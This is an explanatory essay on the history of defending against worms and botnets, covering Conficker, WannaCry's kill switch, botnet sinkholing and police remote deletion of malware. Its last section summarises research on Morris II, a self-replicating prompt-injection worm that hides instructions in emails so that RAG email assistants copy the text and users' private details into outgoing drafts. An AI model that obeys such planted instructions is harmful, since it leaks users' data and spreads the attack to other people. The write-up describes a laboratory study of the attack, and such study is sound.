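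Real logs consist mostly of ordinary traffic, and many walks end up following it. Those walks go in different directions, while the walks that follow the infection keep meeting. Xie and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on recorded traffic, and found that it also worked on slow worms designed to hide among normal connections. The method relies on infection passing from machine to machine through logged connections and ignores what those connections contain, so in principle it would work on a worm that changed its attack for every target.

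The method can trace a worm only as far back as the connection logs reach. A company or university can record every connection inside its own network, but if the worm came from outside, the walks lead only to the first machine infected inside that network, which may be many generations away from the true origin. Tracing the worm further requires logs from other networks, and those logs reveal whom each customer or employee has been communicating with.

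Xie, Sekar and colleagues followed up with *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, which proposed an alliance of networks that would carry out the walks together. When a walk crosses from one network to another, the two exchange only records of the traffic between them, which both already hold. Each member gets better at investigating attacks on its own network even if few others join, an incentive that packet marking had lacked. But each member must have been keeping logs before anyone knew there was a worm.

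## Taking over the channels that malware listens to, 2008 to 2017

Most worms up to 2004 carried all their instructions with them. By 2008, the people behind the largest outbreaks wanted to keep using infected computers to send spam or to rent out to other criminals, so their programs regularly fetched orders and updates. Defenders could now stop an operator by taking over the source of those orders, without finding the first infected machine or cleaning any of the others.

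In late 2008 the hosting centre McColo went offline, taking down the control servers of Srizbi, one of the world's largest spam botnets. The security company FireEye worked out which domain names the infected machines would try next and registered them before the operators could. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the operators regained control of the botnet. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, treats the Srizbi effort as a precursor to the much larger one against the Conficker worm, which began a few weeks later.

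### Conficker's daily list of names

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited. In January 2009, one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. By then a second version, Conficker B, was also spreading on USB sticks and through easily guessed passwords.

Machines infected with Conficker looked for updates at domain names that changed daily, instead of at a fixed control server. Every machine put the current date into the same formula, which produced the same list of 250 random-looking names, and tried those names every three hours. The malware's author could use the formula to find the list for a future date, register one name from it, and put an update there for every infected machine that was online that day. Blocking the previous day's names did not stop updates, because the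 machines were already using a new list.

But every copy of the worm contained the formula, so researchers could easily extract it and calculate the names in advance. They could then register a name and use it as a sinkhole to see which machines were infected. They couldn't send those machines commands, because the worm's author had used cryptography to prevent others from hijacking the botnet by registering a name.

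At 250 names a day, keeping the author out for a year meant blocking or buying more than 91,000 names. Researchers, Microsoft, antivirus companies and the Shadowserver Foundation asked the registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, for help. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), the registries could block names faster and far more cheaply than anyone could buy them. This informal alliance became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, but nobody had publicly identified the author by the time the Rendon review came out.

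### The author's answer

The author was evidently watching the defenders. A revision in February 2009 added a way to update infected machines without using a domain name. SRI International, a research institute that analyzed the worm, described the next version, Conficker C, as a major restructuring that left as little as 15% of version B's code untouched. From 1 April, machines running version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. The working group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to cooperate.

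A machine running version C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so one open name would reach only about 1% of machines. Defenders still had to block nearly every name. Suppose they blocked 99.8% of them and left 100 open. If each machine picks its 500 names at random, the chance that it misses all 100 is about 0.998^500, or 37%. An author who registered all 100 could update the other 63% of machines in one day. Defenders also could not simply block the whole list, because with that many names some were bound to match existing websites.

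Some members of the group thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to wear them out, and that the real danger was version C's peer-to-peer channel, through which infected machines could pass updates to each other. Events in April supported this view, when an update called Conficker E reached machines running version C through their peers even though the group had blocked most of the names. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software meant to frighten people into paying, and deleted itself on 3 May. SRI International wrote at the time that defenders had nothing comparable to domain blocking for hindering the peer network.

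### What the working group achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them considered it a success that they had kept the author from taking control of the botnet. The group as a whole thought its biggest failure was not getting infected computers cleaned.

The blocking was a partial success. Nearly a million machines still moved from the earlier versions to version C, many of them through a few version B names that the author managed to use. The people who judged the effort had also taken part in it. The review concedes that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", perhaps because the attention had made using the botnet too risky. Still, the blocking kept several million machines out of the author's reach for as long as it continued, far more than FireEye had managed against Srizbi.

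A year after the outbreak, about 6 million internet addresses still showed infections with versions A or B, which the working group took to mean between 5 and 13 million computers. The number had levelled off, and cleaning was not reducing it. The review, dated June 2010, still put it in the millions. Version C, which defenders controlled least, shrank from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Versions A and B kept spreading without any orders, but version C could not infect new machines, so the botnet permanently lost every version C computer that somebody cleaned or threw away.

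Infected computers were hard to clean, partly because later versions of the worm blocked the websites of antivirus companies and turned off Windows updates. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in. Members of the group said afterwards that they should have worked on cleaning from the start and talked more with internet providers, though some doubted that anyone could have cleaned every machine.

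### False entries in the list of peers

Conficker used its peer network as a backup, but other botnets used one as their main channel, so defenders had no central server to seize and no daily list of domain names to block. Each infected machine in these botnets kept a peer list, which held the addresses of some other infected machines, and regularly contacted them for new commands and more addresses.

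The weakness of this design is that a machine has no reliable way to check who its peers are. Anyone who has worked out the botnet's protocol can join and pass on false addresses. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), described how defenders can use this to turn a network without a centre into one that has a centre, which they control:

1. They introduce their sinkholes to as many infected machines as possible, as if the sinkholes were ordinary peers.
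2. They overwrite the other entries in each machine's list, until it holds only sinkholes and addresses that lead nowhere.
3. They block any backup channel through which the machines could find the operator again.

Between 60% and 87% of the machines that the researchers found by asking peers for their lists were behind firewalls or similar equipment, as most of Sality's still were in 2026. False addresses could therefore reach them only when they contacted a sinkhole or another infected machine. Such equipment also made botnets hard to count. In one day, a program that went from peer to peer collecting addresses found about 64,000 in the Zeus botnet, while a planted peer that waited for visitors recorded about 193,000. The higher figure was an overcount because home connections change address. Zeus gave each machine a permanent identifier, and counting those gave a total of about 140,000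 machines.

The researchers built prototypes of these attacks and tried them on the four families of peer-to-peer botnet then active.

| Botnet | What happens to false entries | Backup channel | Can defenders sinkhole it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | They can replace a whole list at once | A domain name, which machines use only if no peer answers | Yes, relatively easily |
| ZeroAccess | They can replace a whole list, but new entries soon push them out, so defenders must keep sending them | None, though other malware it installed might restore contact | Yes, over time |
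| Zeus | Each message replaces at most ten, and machines block addresses that contact them too often | 1,000 new domain names a week | With difficulty |
| Sality | They cannot easily displace peers that have a good record | None, with the same reservation as for ZeroAccess | With difficulty |

How easily defenders could disrupt a botnet was a poor guide to how long it would last. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived in the study, though Rossow and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to sinkhole. Sinkholing it still required someone to learn its protocol and keep servers running against it, possibly for years.

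Defenders could have ordered machines infected by Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet, to delete the malware, because those machines ran any program that a peer sent them. By 2012, all the active botnets accepted only commands carrying the operator's digital signature, which nobody else could forge. Poisoning the peer lists could therefore isolate the infected machines but not clean them. The researchers preferred sinkholes to breaking the network into pieces, because a sinkhole records which machines are infected, which can help with cleaning them, and because breaking up the network is usually irreversible.

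### GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

The Zeus botnet in the study, better known as GameOver Zeus, stole online banking passwords. Its backup channel was the main difficulty. A machine that had received no update for seven days first tried addresses built into the program, then a selection of the week's 1,000 domain names. Defenders who only poisoned the peer lists would have had about a week before machines began to reconnect.

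At the end of May 2014, the FBI, police forces in other countries and several security companies attacked both channels at the same time. They filled the peer lists with false entries and used court orders to take control of the backup names. Blocking 1,000 names a week was manageable by then, since Conficker C had generated that many every half hour. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the network, but could not arrest him in Russia.

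By contrast, the operator of Kelihos built a new version after researchers sinkholed the first in September 2011, and another after they sinkholed the second in March 2012. According to the 2013 study, the same method would work on the third version because its design had hardly changed. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes the April 2017 operation against the fifth version, which had been running since 2013 and included an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines. This time police arrested the operator, Pyotr Levashov, and the FBI used a newly changed warrant rule to have a false peer list spread through the network. Within days, 50,541 infected machines had contacted the sinkhole.

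The technical method had worked on Kelihos from the beginning, but the earlier operations had not included Levashov's arrest. The arrest mattered because he had also run Kelihos's two predecessors, Storm and Waledac, and had a long record of starting again.

### The address that stopped WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a month after Levashov's arrest, WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding a ransom in Bitcoin. It spread through a Windows flaw using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the versions of Windows it still supported. In England, at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, were infected or disconnected themselves as a precaution. The NHS cancelled 6,912 appointments in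 a week.

Before doing anything else on a new machine, WannaCry tried to contact a website at a long, meaningless address, and it stopped if it got an answer. The address was unregistered until Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, found it in a sample and registered it. *WannaCry* (2017), published by his employer, Kryptos Logic, says he was collecting intelligence on the malware at the time. Registering such names was by then routine, because researchers could direct the malware's traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole, and see how far the infection had spread. Registering this one also switched the worm off, about seven hours after the outbreak began.

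The check was probably a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, as MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and many sandboxes answer every internet request so that the program keeps running and analysts can see what it does. An answer from an unregistered address is therefore a sign that the program is in a sandbox. Using one fixed address was a mistake because, once Hutchins registered it, every computer with an internet connection looked like a sandbox.

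The other common theory is that WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread too far. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) finds neither theory satisfactory, since anyone who works in security would expect a researcher to register the name very quickly. Hutchins has also said that the code shows signs of having escaped before it was finished, which might explain why it still contained such a crude check. On any of these accounts, defenders were lucky, because they hadn't looked for a kill switch. According to one retelling, Observer-Reporter's *What CISOs need to learn from WannaCry*, they took three hours to realise that they had activated one.

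The switch worked only while the worm could reach the address. Somebody running a botnet flooded the address with junk traffic to try to knock it offline, and French police seized two of the researchers' servers because they believed the servers were helping to spread the worm. Some internet providers and company firewalls may have blocked the address as malicious, which would have left the machines behind them exposed. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new variant that checked a different address, which the company registered. More than two years later, the worm was still affecting thousands of computers, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*.

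### What the switch was worth

Estimates of how many machines WannaCry reached before the kill switch was activated differ widely. Halstead and Righetti use a figure of 230,000 in their study for GovAI. Kryptos Logic told the US Congress that, judging from the traffic to its servers, 1 to 2 million systems might have been affected.

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion. They scaled up a published estimate that English hospitals and specialist clinics had lost about £6 million, and they say they have little confidence in the result. Their upper limit is $4 billion, which assumes that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, a more destructive worm from the same year. By August 2017, about 330 victims had paid the attackers a total of just over $140,000.

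Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when the switch stopped it. Another 13 hours at that rate would have brought it to 444 million machines, more than all the vulnerable Windows computers in use. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion. They reject that figure as too high because growth slows as targets run out, owners would have unplugged and patched their computers, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining machines are infected. Their other methods gave $25 billion and $408 billion, and scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's ranged from $85 billion to $193 billion.

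The switch accounts for only part of the difference between $1 billion and $100 billion, because the doubling model also assumes that nobody had installed a patch, even though one had been available for two months. The estimates are for 2017, and the same worm might do less damage today because security has improved.

### NotPetya had no address to register

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, using the same leaked exploit. Its operators, whom Halstead and Righetti identify as Russian, broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent the malware to customers as an automatic update. Hutchins explained to TechCentral that it then spread inside each customer's local network, whereas WannaCry also searched the wider internet for victims. NotPetya entered the network of the shipping company Maersk through one computer with M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian office.

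Defenders had no channel to take over, because NotPetya did not wait for orders or check an address before it began wiping disks. Researchers found that it would not run on a computer that already had a file with a certain name, much as a directory with the right name had kept out the Morris worm in 1988. But somebody had to create the file on each computer, and by the time the advice spread, NotPetya had done most of its damage.

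NotPetya infected perhaps 660,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine, and caused about $10 billion in damage. The damage estimate rests mainly on one academic study, which added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the businesses that depended on them. NotPetya could have been worse. Halstead and Righetti point out that a small change would have let it spread between networks as WannaCry did, and its developers seem to have left that out to concentrate the damage on Ukraine.

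### Who made WannaCry

Stopping WannaCry took seven hours, but prosecutors did not charge anyone until 13 months later, in June 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer called Park Jin Hyok. The FBI agent Shields explains in *Criminal Complaint* (2018) that investigators drew on about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on 85 formal requests to other countries. They identified Park by comparing WannaCry with older malware and then looking at who had used the servers and accounts behind the older malware, rather than by following infections back to the first infected machine.

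They began with two earlier versions of WannaCry, one from February 2017 and one from March and April, which had infected few victims because they could not spread across the internet by themselves. Apart from the part that spreads, the versions were nearly identical, and the FBI found no sign that the source code had ever been public. The ransom notes of the second and third versions both named their author as "Messi". Someone had spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note and only four on the later one, which suggests that the later note was adapted from the earlier. Whoever collected the ransoms from these two versions used the same uncommon test release of the Tor browser.

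Shields then connects the early versions to a group that attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The February version used a table of values to disguise its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic. The same table appeared in malware found at Sony and at a bank in the Philippines, but that older malware did not use it. A copycat would be unlikely to look for it there, so Shields concludes that the same people probably wrote all of these programs using the same library of code.

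The group's attacks also shared servers. The malware that installed the second version of WannaCry received commands from a computer in Saudi Arabia. In April 2015, a worm called Brambul had broken into that computer and emailed the computer's password to an account the group controlled. That August, the group used the same computer to create an email account, from which it sent malicious messages to banks in Bangladesh.

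Investigators connected Park to the case through his email accounts. He worked for Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government, and had spent some time at its office in Dalian, China, where he used several accounts in his own name. The group carried out its attacks from other accounts, many of them in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", which investigators think was an alias. It tried to keep the two sets of accounts separate, but some links remained. One alias account held an encrypted file in online storage that had been shared with only one other account, which was Park's. Address books in each set also listed accounts from the other, and people had logged in to both sets from the same North Korean internet addresses.

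Shields claims less about Park than the headlines suggested. The complaint only had to show probable cause, which is enough for an arrest warrant but far less than a conviction requires. Shields describes Park as one member of a conspiracy, accepts that other people may have used his accounts, and doesn't specify which part of WannaCry he wrote, if any. In Lin's terms, the complaint makes a fairly strong case about who the sponsor was, but a much weaker one about who was at the keyboard.

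Even the case against the group depends on every step of the argument being correct. emptywheel's *In media res*, a commentary on the complaint, objects that the FBI mainly tied the first version of WannaCry to North Korea and then argued from one version to the next. The complaint gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, someone who was 90% sure that all three versions had the same author, and 90% sure that this author belonged to the group behind the Sony attack, should be only about 81% sure that the group made the worm of May 2017. If they were also 90% sure that Park belonged to the group, they should be about 73% sure that all three claims were true.

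Some of the evidence does bear directly on the version that spread. Someone using a North Korean IP address already linked to the group visited a researcher's blog about the leaked exploit on five days between 23 April and 12 May, the day of the outbreak. The researcher's company had published working code on 9 May, and part of it probably ended up in WannaCry, but many other people were also following the blog. The files containing the ransom text fit the FBI's case less well, because they suggested a computer set to South Korean time, which North Korea had stopped using in 2015.

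In 2021, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment that charged Park and two other men as members of North Korea's military intelligence agency. According to the earlier complaint, Park had returned to North Korea by 2014. American arrest warrants have no force there, and no court has tested the evidence against him.

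## Police deleting malware from private computers, 2016 to 2025

Millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm more than a year after defenders cut it off from its author. Between 2019 and 2025, police in Europe and the United States went beyond cutting malware off and used the operators' own channels to change or delete it on infected computers. The computers' owners had not agreed to this and usually didn't know they were infected.

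Deleting malware remotely from private computers had been technically possible since the Storm botnet, but entering a stranger's computer was illegal even with good intentions, so police needed permission from someone other than the owners.

### One warrant for many districts

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants in the United States. Until 2016, it generally let a magistrate judge authorise searches only in the judge's own district. The Department of Justice (2013) asked the committee that drafts the rules to change this one. The department argued that a large botnet could require action in all 94 federal court districts, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice (Congressional Research Service, *Disrupting Botnets*, 2024). The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2016, after a three-year review (Coppage, *The New Rule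 41*).

A single US magistrate judge can now authorise remote searches of computers across the country if the computers are in at least five judicial districts and someone has damaged them in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most botnets span at least five districts. Damage is easy to show because the act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and prosecutors argue that installing malware meets this definition.

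The amendment settled which judge could sign the warrant, but it refers only to searching computers and seizing or copying information, and does not mention deletion. Prosecutors therefore describe deletion as a kind of seizure, because the malware is evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, and deleting it takes the tool away from the criminals. The drafting committee expected investigators to install software remotely on many victims' computers under a single warrant, and an FBI agent quoted the committee's statement of this in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, filed in December 2023. But the committee was describing software for searching computers and seizing information, and it is less clear that it had deletion in mind.

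Officers who search a house must leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt. For a remote search, the amended rule requires only "reasonable efforts" to deliver them, by any means reasonably likely to reach the owner. A court can delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days after the search, if telling owners at once might lead suspects to destroy evidence or otherwise endanger the investigation. Officers normally have to carry out a warrant within 14 days. Judges have let the FBI act at any hour, because infected machines may connect at night.

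### An empty update for Retadup

In July 2019, French police changed malware on far more machines, with a prosecutor's authorisation. The Retadup worm spread mainly on USB sticks and used its victims' computers to generate the cryptocurrency Monero. The antivirus company Avast found it on 200,000 customers' machines and reported it to the digital crime unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The operators kept moving their control server from country to country, and it was then in the Paris region.

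The head of the gendarmes' team explained the operation in Futura's *FIC 2020 : la cybergendarmerie fait l'autopsie de l'anéantissement d'un réseau de botnets* (2020). The team copied the operators' server without disturbing it and saw that infected machines contacted it for instructions every 30 seconds. The team had 11 versions of the malware, all with the same design flaw. When the server announced an update, the malware stopped what it was doing to fetch the new instructions, and if the file was empty, it did nothing further. The gendarmes replaced the operators' server with their own and announced an empty update. The FBI helped redirect domain names registered in the United States.

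Accounts differ on whether this removed Retadup. Avast wrote that a "disinfection server" had made the malware self-destruct. The team leader told Futura that the gendarmes had not disinfected anything and that the malware was still on the computers as an empty shell. The team had a legal reason to insist on this, because prosecutors had warned it that using a script to neutralise the network would be illegal. The distinction is thin, since the empty file also changed how a program ran on somebody else's computer. The size of the operation is also uncertain. SC Media's *Authorities free 850,000 machines from grasp of Retadup worm* gives one figure, while a French account counted about 1.26 million.

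That account comes from InCyber's *A release of digital hostages*, by Watin-Augouard, a retired Gendarmerie general and so hardly neutral. He conceded that France's computer crime law did not explicitly cover the situation. But he argued that the law protects an owner's will against intruders, and that the gendarmes had freed the owners' computers from an intruder. If anyone brought charges, the gendarmes could rely on an article of the penal code that accepts computer security as a legitimate reason for certain acts. Nobody had sued, so no court had ruled on these arguments.

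### Emotet's police-made update

The next large case was Emotet, a botnet that grew through spam and delivered other criminals' ransomware. Police in several countries gained access to its servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that had been infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. From 26 January 2021, one of those servers sent out a file made by police instead of Emotet's usual update. At first, the file only isolated the malware on each machine, by changing its encryption keys and replacing its list of servers with a list of police servers. A timer in the file then triggered the malware's deletion on 25 April.

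Germany's Federal Criminal Police, which had produced the file, described the new servers as a way of securing evidence. German criminal procedure had rules on evidence and on covert searches, but none written for deleting a program from a victim's computer. Dutch police, who controlled some of the servers, had more explicit powers. Since March 2019, Dutch law had let them enter a computer that a suspect was using and make data on it inaccessible, if a judge agreed. That power plainly covers a criminal's server, but applying it to a victim's laptop requires arguing that whoever controls the laptop is also using it.

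The file was reaching computers in the United States, although American investigators had not sent it. In the Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an FBI agent asked for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were acting jointly. It was the fourth such application in about a month. By 19 February, about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 American computers that appeared to be infected had received the file. Emotet tried to contact its servers about every fifteen minutes, but a computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and reached the one server that held it.

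### The Exchange web shells

In April 2021, the FBI itself deleted malicious code from private servers. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had used previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to plant web shells, which are small scripts that let an intruder run commands on a server from a web browser. After Microsoft published the flaws on 2 March, other groups rushed to use them, and the press estimated that at least 60,000 customers were affected.

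Most owners removed the web shells once they knew about them. But at the end of March, hundreds planted by one early group were still on American servers, despite a public campaign by the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency. These were hard to find because each had its own file name and location. The agent who applied for the warrant thought most of the remaining owners would never remove them.

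According to the agent's sworn statement, attached to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI had the passwords to the web shells. For each one, it would log in, copy the script as evidence and send a command to delete only that file. It had tested this on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. In *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation*, the law firm Alston & Bird called the method novel for the FBI because it removed malware from computers without their owners' knowledge.

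Deleting the web shells closed one way into the Microsoft Exchange servers, but the FBI did not patch the flaws or look for anything else that hackers had installed through the shells, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). An owner who had missed the shell had quite possibly missed the patch too, in which case hackers could break in again the same day.

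### QakBot and the FBI's own software

Taking over QakBot was more complicated. Its operators rented out access to infected computers, and ransomware groups including Conti and Black Basta used that access to get into companies. Between October 2021 and April 2023, victims paid about $58 million in ransoms in attacks that earned QakBot's operators a fee.

Every one to four minutes, an infected computer tried to reach the operators through a list of 10 to 20 relays, which were other victims' computers with an extra module installed. The relays passed its messages through a second layer of servers to the server that sent commands. The FBI had got into the operators' computers and obtained their encryption keys. According to an affidavit that the Department of Justice (2023) filed in August 2023, the FBI would use the keys to order each relay to replace the extra module with one written by the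 FBI. The replacement would contain a new key, which would lock the operators out. The FBI would then order the relays to forward all messages to an FBI server, which would respond to an infected computer's requests for commands by instructing it to download an uninstaller.

Here the FBI installed its own programs on bystanders' computers, whereas in the Exchange case it had only used a command to delete a file. The agent stated that the FBI had tested both programs extensively and reviewed their source code, and that neither collected the contents of files. Outsiders could later check some of this, because Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* reproduced the uninstaller's digital fingerprint, which identifies the exact file, and pointed to an independent analysis by the security company Secureworks.

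The FBI found that 700,000 computers had been infected with QakBot at some time between September 2022 and June 2023, about 200,000 of them in the United States. News reports often attached the 700,000 figure to this operation, but it is not the number of computers cleaned. The uninstaller left in place any ransomware or password-stealing program that had arrived through QakBot. Investigators recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023) reports that the investigators gave the credentials to two websites where people could check whether their own were included.

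### Router changes that owners could undo

In January 2024, the FBI deleted malware from routers that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was using to hide its spying. Criminals had first installed a program called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers whose owners had never changed the factory password, and the GRU had then added its own tools. Deleting the malware alone would have left the routers open to reinfection, so the FBI also changed their settings.

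The FBI used Moobot to copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files. It then changed each router's firewall rules to block management from the internet. Owners could still manage the router from inside their own network, and could reverse the change from there or by resetting the router to its factory settings. A reset also restores the factory password, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned that the router is open to infection again unless the owner chooses a new one.

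The criminals who ran the botnet recovered part of it within days. Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* reports that legal limits and technical problems had prevented the FBI from cleaning all the routers, and that the operator moved some of the uncleaned ones to a new control server in early February. The botnet also included small Raspberry Pi computers and rented servers in data centres, and more than 350 of those servers were still compromised after the operation.

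The FBI had faced the same difficulty the month before, when it removed malware called KV Botnet from hundreds of old Cisco and NetGear routers that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government were using as relays. Restarting a router removed the malware, but the manufacturers no longer issued patches, so the router could be reinfected immediately. The FBI therefore changed settings on these routers too. A judge signed the warrant on 6 December 2023. According to Lumen's *KV-botnet*, the botnet's operators worked for eight hours without a break on 8 December to rebuild their network.

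### PlugX, step by step

PlugX was the simplest case technically, because the malware already contained a command to delete itself. A group of hackers paid by the Chinese government used this version to steal files, and it spread from computer to computer on USB sticks. The procedure is set out in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, from December 2024:

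1. **Control the server.** This version of PlugX took orders from a single fixed internet address. The French security company Sekoia discovered the server in September 2023, and French police controlled it by July 2024, Courthouse News reported.
2. **Confirm the delete command.** On receiving it, the malware deletes its files and the settings that start it when the computer boots. It then stops, and a temporary script deletes the program, its folder and the script itself.
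3. **Test it.** The FBI checked that the command did not affect legitimate files or send back any of their content.
4. **Send it.** Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, police first asked for its internet address. Only computers in the United States got the delete command under the American warrants.
5. **Log it.** The FBI counted how many computers it sent the command to each day.
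6. **Notify the owner.** The FBI sent the warrant to the internet provider behind each address, asked it to inform the customer, and published a general notice.

The FBI couldn't speed up the operation because it had to wait for each computer to contact the server. A judge issued the first 14-day warrant on 28 August 2024, and the ninth and last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks, or roughly 33 a day. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can appear under many addresses, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of the infected computers the FBI reached. In December, the agent still expected to find numerous infected machines. The delete command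 also didn't remove the malware from the USB sticks, which could reinfect a cleaned computer.

### Objections to remote deletion

Magistrate judges hear only from the government when they decide on a warrant. They granted these applications without hearing the computer owners' side, so most replies to objections come from prosecutors.

One objection to these operations is that the owners have done nothing wrong. In the KV Botnet affidavit, the Department of Justice relied on *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allows police to search the property of people they don't suspect if it probably holds evidence or tools of a crime. The department added that deleting malware remotely intrudes less than collecting hundreds of routers from people's homes. That is true, but the realistic alternative was to leave the routers alone and write to the owners, since no police force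 would have collected them.

The risk that a deletion command will harm a computer is harder to dismiss. For the KV Botnet, the FBI tested its command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the network. But a laboratory test can't cover everything that owners have installed or altered, and a server that fails might belong to a hospital. The Justice Department's announcements report no damage. This is weak evidence that there was none, because an owner whose computer malfunctioned would not have known for weeks that the FBI had accessed it.

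Most botnets also extend across borders, and a judge in Texas can't authorise a search in Brazil. The QakBot warrant covered only computers in the United States, yet the Department of Justice announced that its servers had also sent the uninstaller to computers elsewhere. Watin-Augouard defended the Retadup operation on the ground that the infected computers had contacted the French server first, and so had in effect requested the disinfection. But the criminals' orders had reached those computers in the same way and were still unlawful. He argued more convincingly that France had acted in good faith, that no country had complained, and that asking each country first would have left the botnet running. The PlugX operation avoided much of the problem by checking where each computer was before sending the command.

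Owners may never read the notice. An internet provider may ignore the FBI's request to pass it on, and a careful customer may delete an unexpected message about malware because it looks like fraud. The French gendarmes did not try to warn owners individually. Watin-Augouard thought that tracing them all would take too long and that official warnings would give fraudsters something to imitate. Prosecutors justify late notice by pointing out that if one owner talks, the hackers can change the malware before the FBI reaches the other computers. This is a good reason to wait weeks, but in the PlugX case the FBI was notifying owners in January 2025, more than four months after the first warrant. Until they were notified, owners had no reason to check what the hackers had taken.

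Deletion can also destroy evidence that the owner needs. The FBI kept a copy of each Exchange web shell, which preserves the intruder's tool but doesn't show what the intruder did with it. The steps in the PlugX affidavit don't include making a copy. A company that learns months later that spies were on its network will want to know when they arrived and which machine they reached first, and the files and settings that PlugX deleted might have helped answer that.

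### Why the commands worked

Digital signatures had kept defenders from forging commands to the peer-to-peer botnets of 2012. Police got around this kind of protection by targeting whatever let the operator control the malware. They took over Emotet's servers, copied QakBot's keys and used the web shells' passwords. PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled one particular address.

In every case, the malware was also a known program that was the same on every machine and accepted a command investigators could send. They could take a sample apart, find or write the command, test it on one computer, and expect the same result on thousands of others. Retadup had 11 versions, but all of them shared the flaw that the gendarmes used. If the program had differed on every machine, the FBI could not have told a judge what the command it planned to send would do.

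The police also had time to do this work. About six weeks passed between Microsoft's report on Exchange and the deletion of the web shells, four months between Avast's report on Retadup and the empty update, and eleven months between the discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant. A worm whose infections doubled every day would run out of computers to infect in less than six weeks.

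## Malware that relies on hosted AI models and software registries, 2024 to 2025

Some malware from 2024 and 2025 depended on servers belonging to legitimate companies, such as AI providers or software registry operators. These companies keep records of who uses their services, and they can close an account or delete a file on their own servers without a warrant. Police, by contrast, needed control of a server and legal permission before they could delete Emotet or PlugX.

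### Morris II, a worm made of text

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a worm that consists only of text and spreads between AI email assistants. They named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988, and released it only in a laboratory. The final version of the paper appeared at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2025.

The assistants it targets store a user's emails. When the user wants help with a new email, the assistant looks up stored ones on similar subjects and passes them to the model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can't reliably distinguish background from instructions, so instructions in a stored email may change what it writes.

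A Morris II email combines wording that gets the model to obey, an instruction to repeat the whole text, and an instruction to do some harm. It spreads in four steps:

1. The attacker sends the email to one user, whose assistant stores it.
2. The user later asks for help with another email, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's text along with ordinary messages.
3. The model copies the text into the draft and adds private details from the user's other emails.
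4. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

Morris II spreads when an email draft is sent, and nobody has to click a link or open an attachment. Cohen and colleagues concede that the private details in the draft remain visible even if the attacker hides the rest, so the worm spreads only where people send drafts without reading them or where software sends them automatically.

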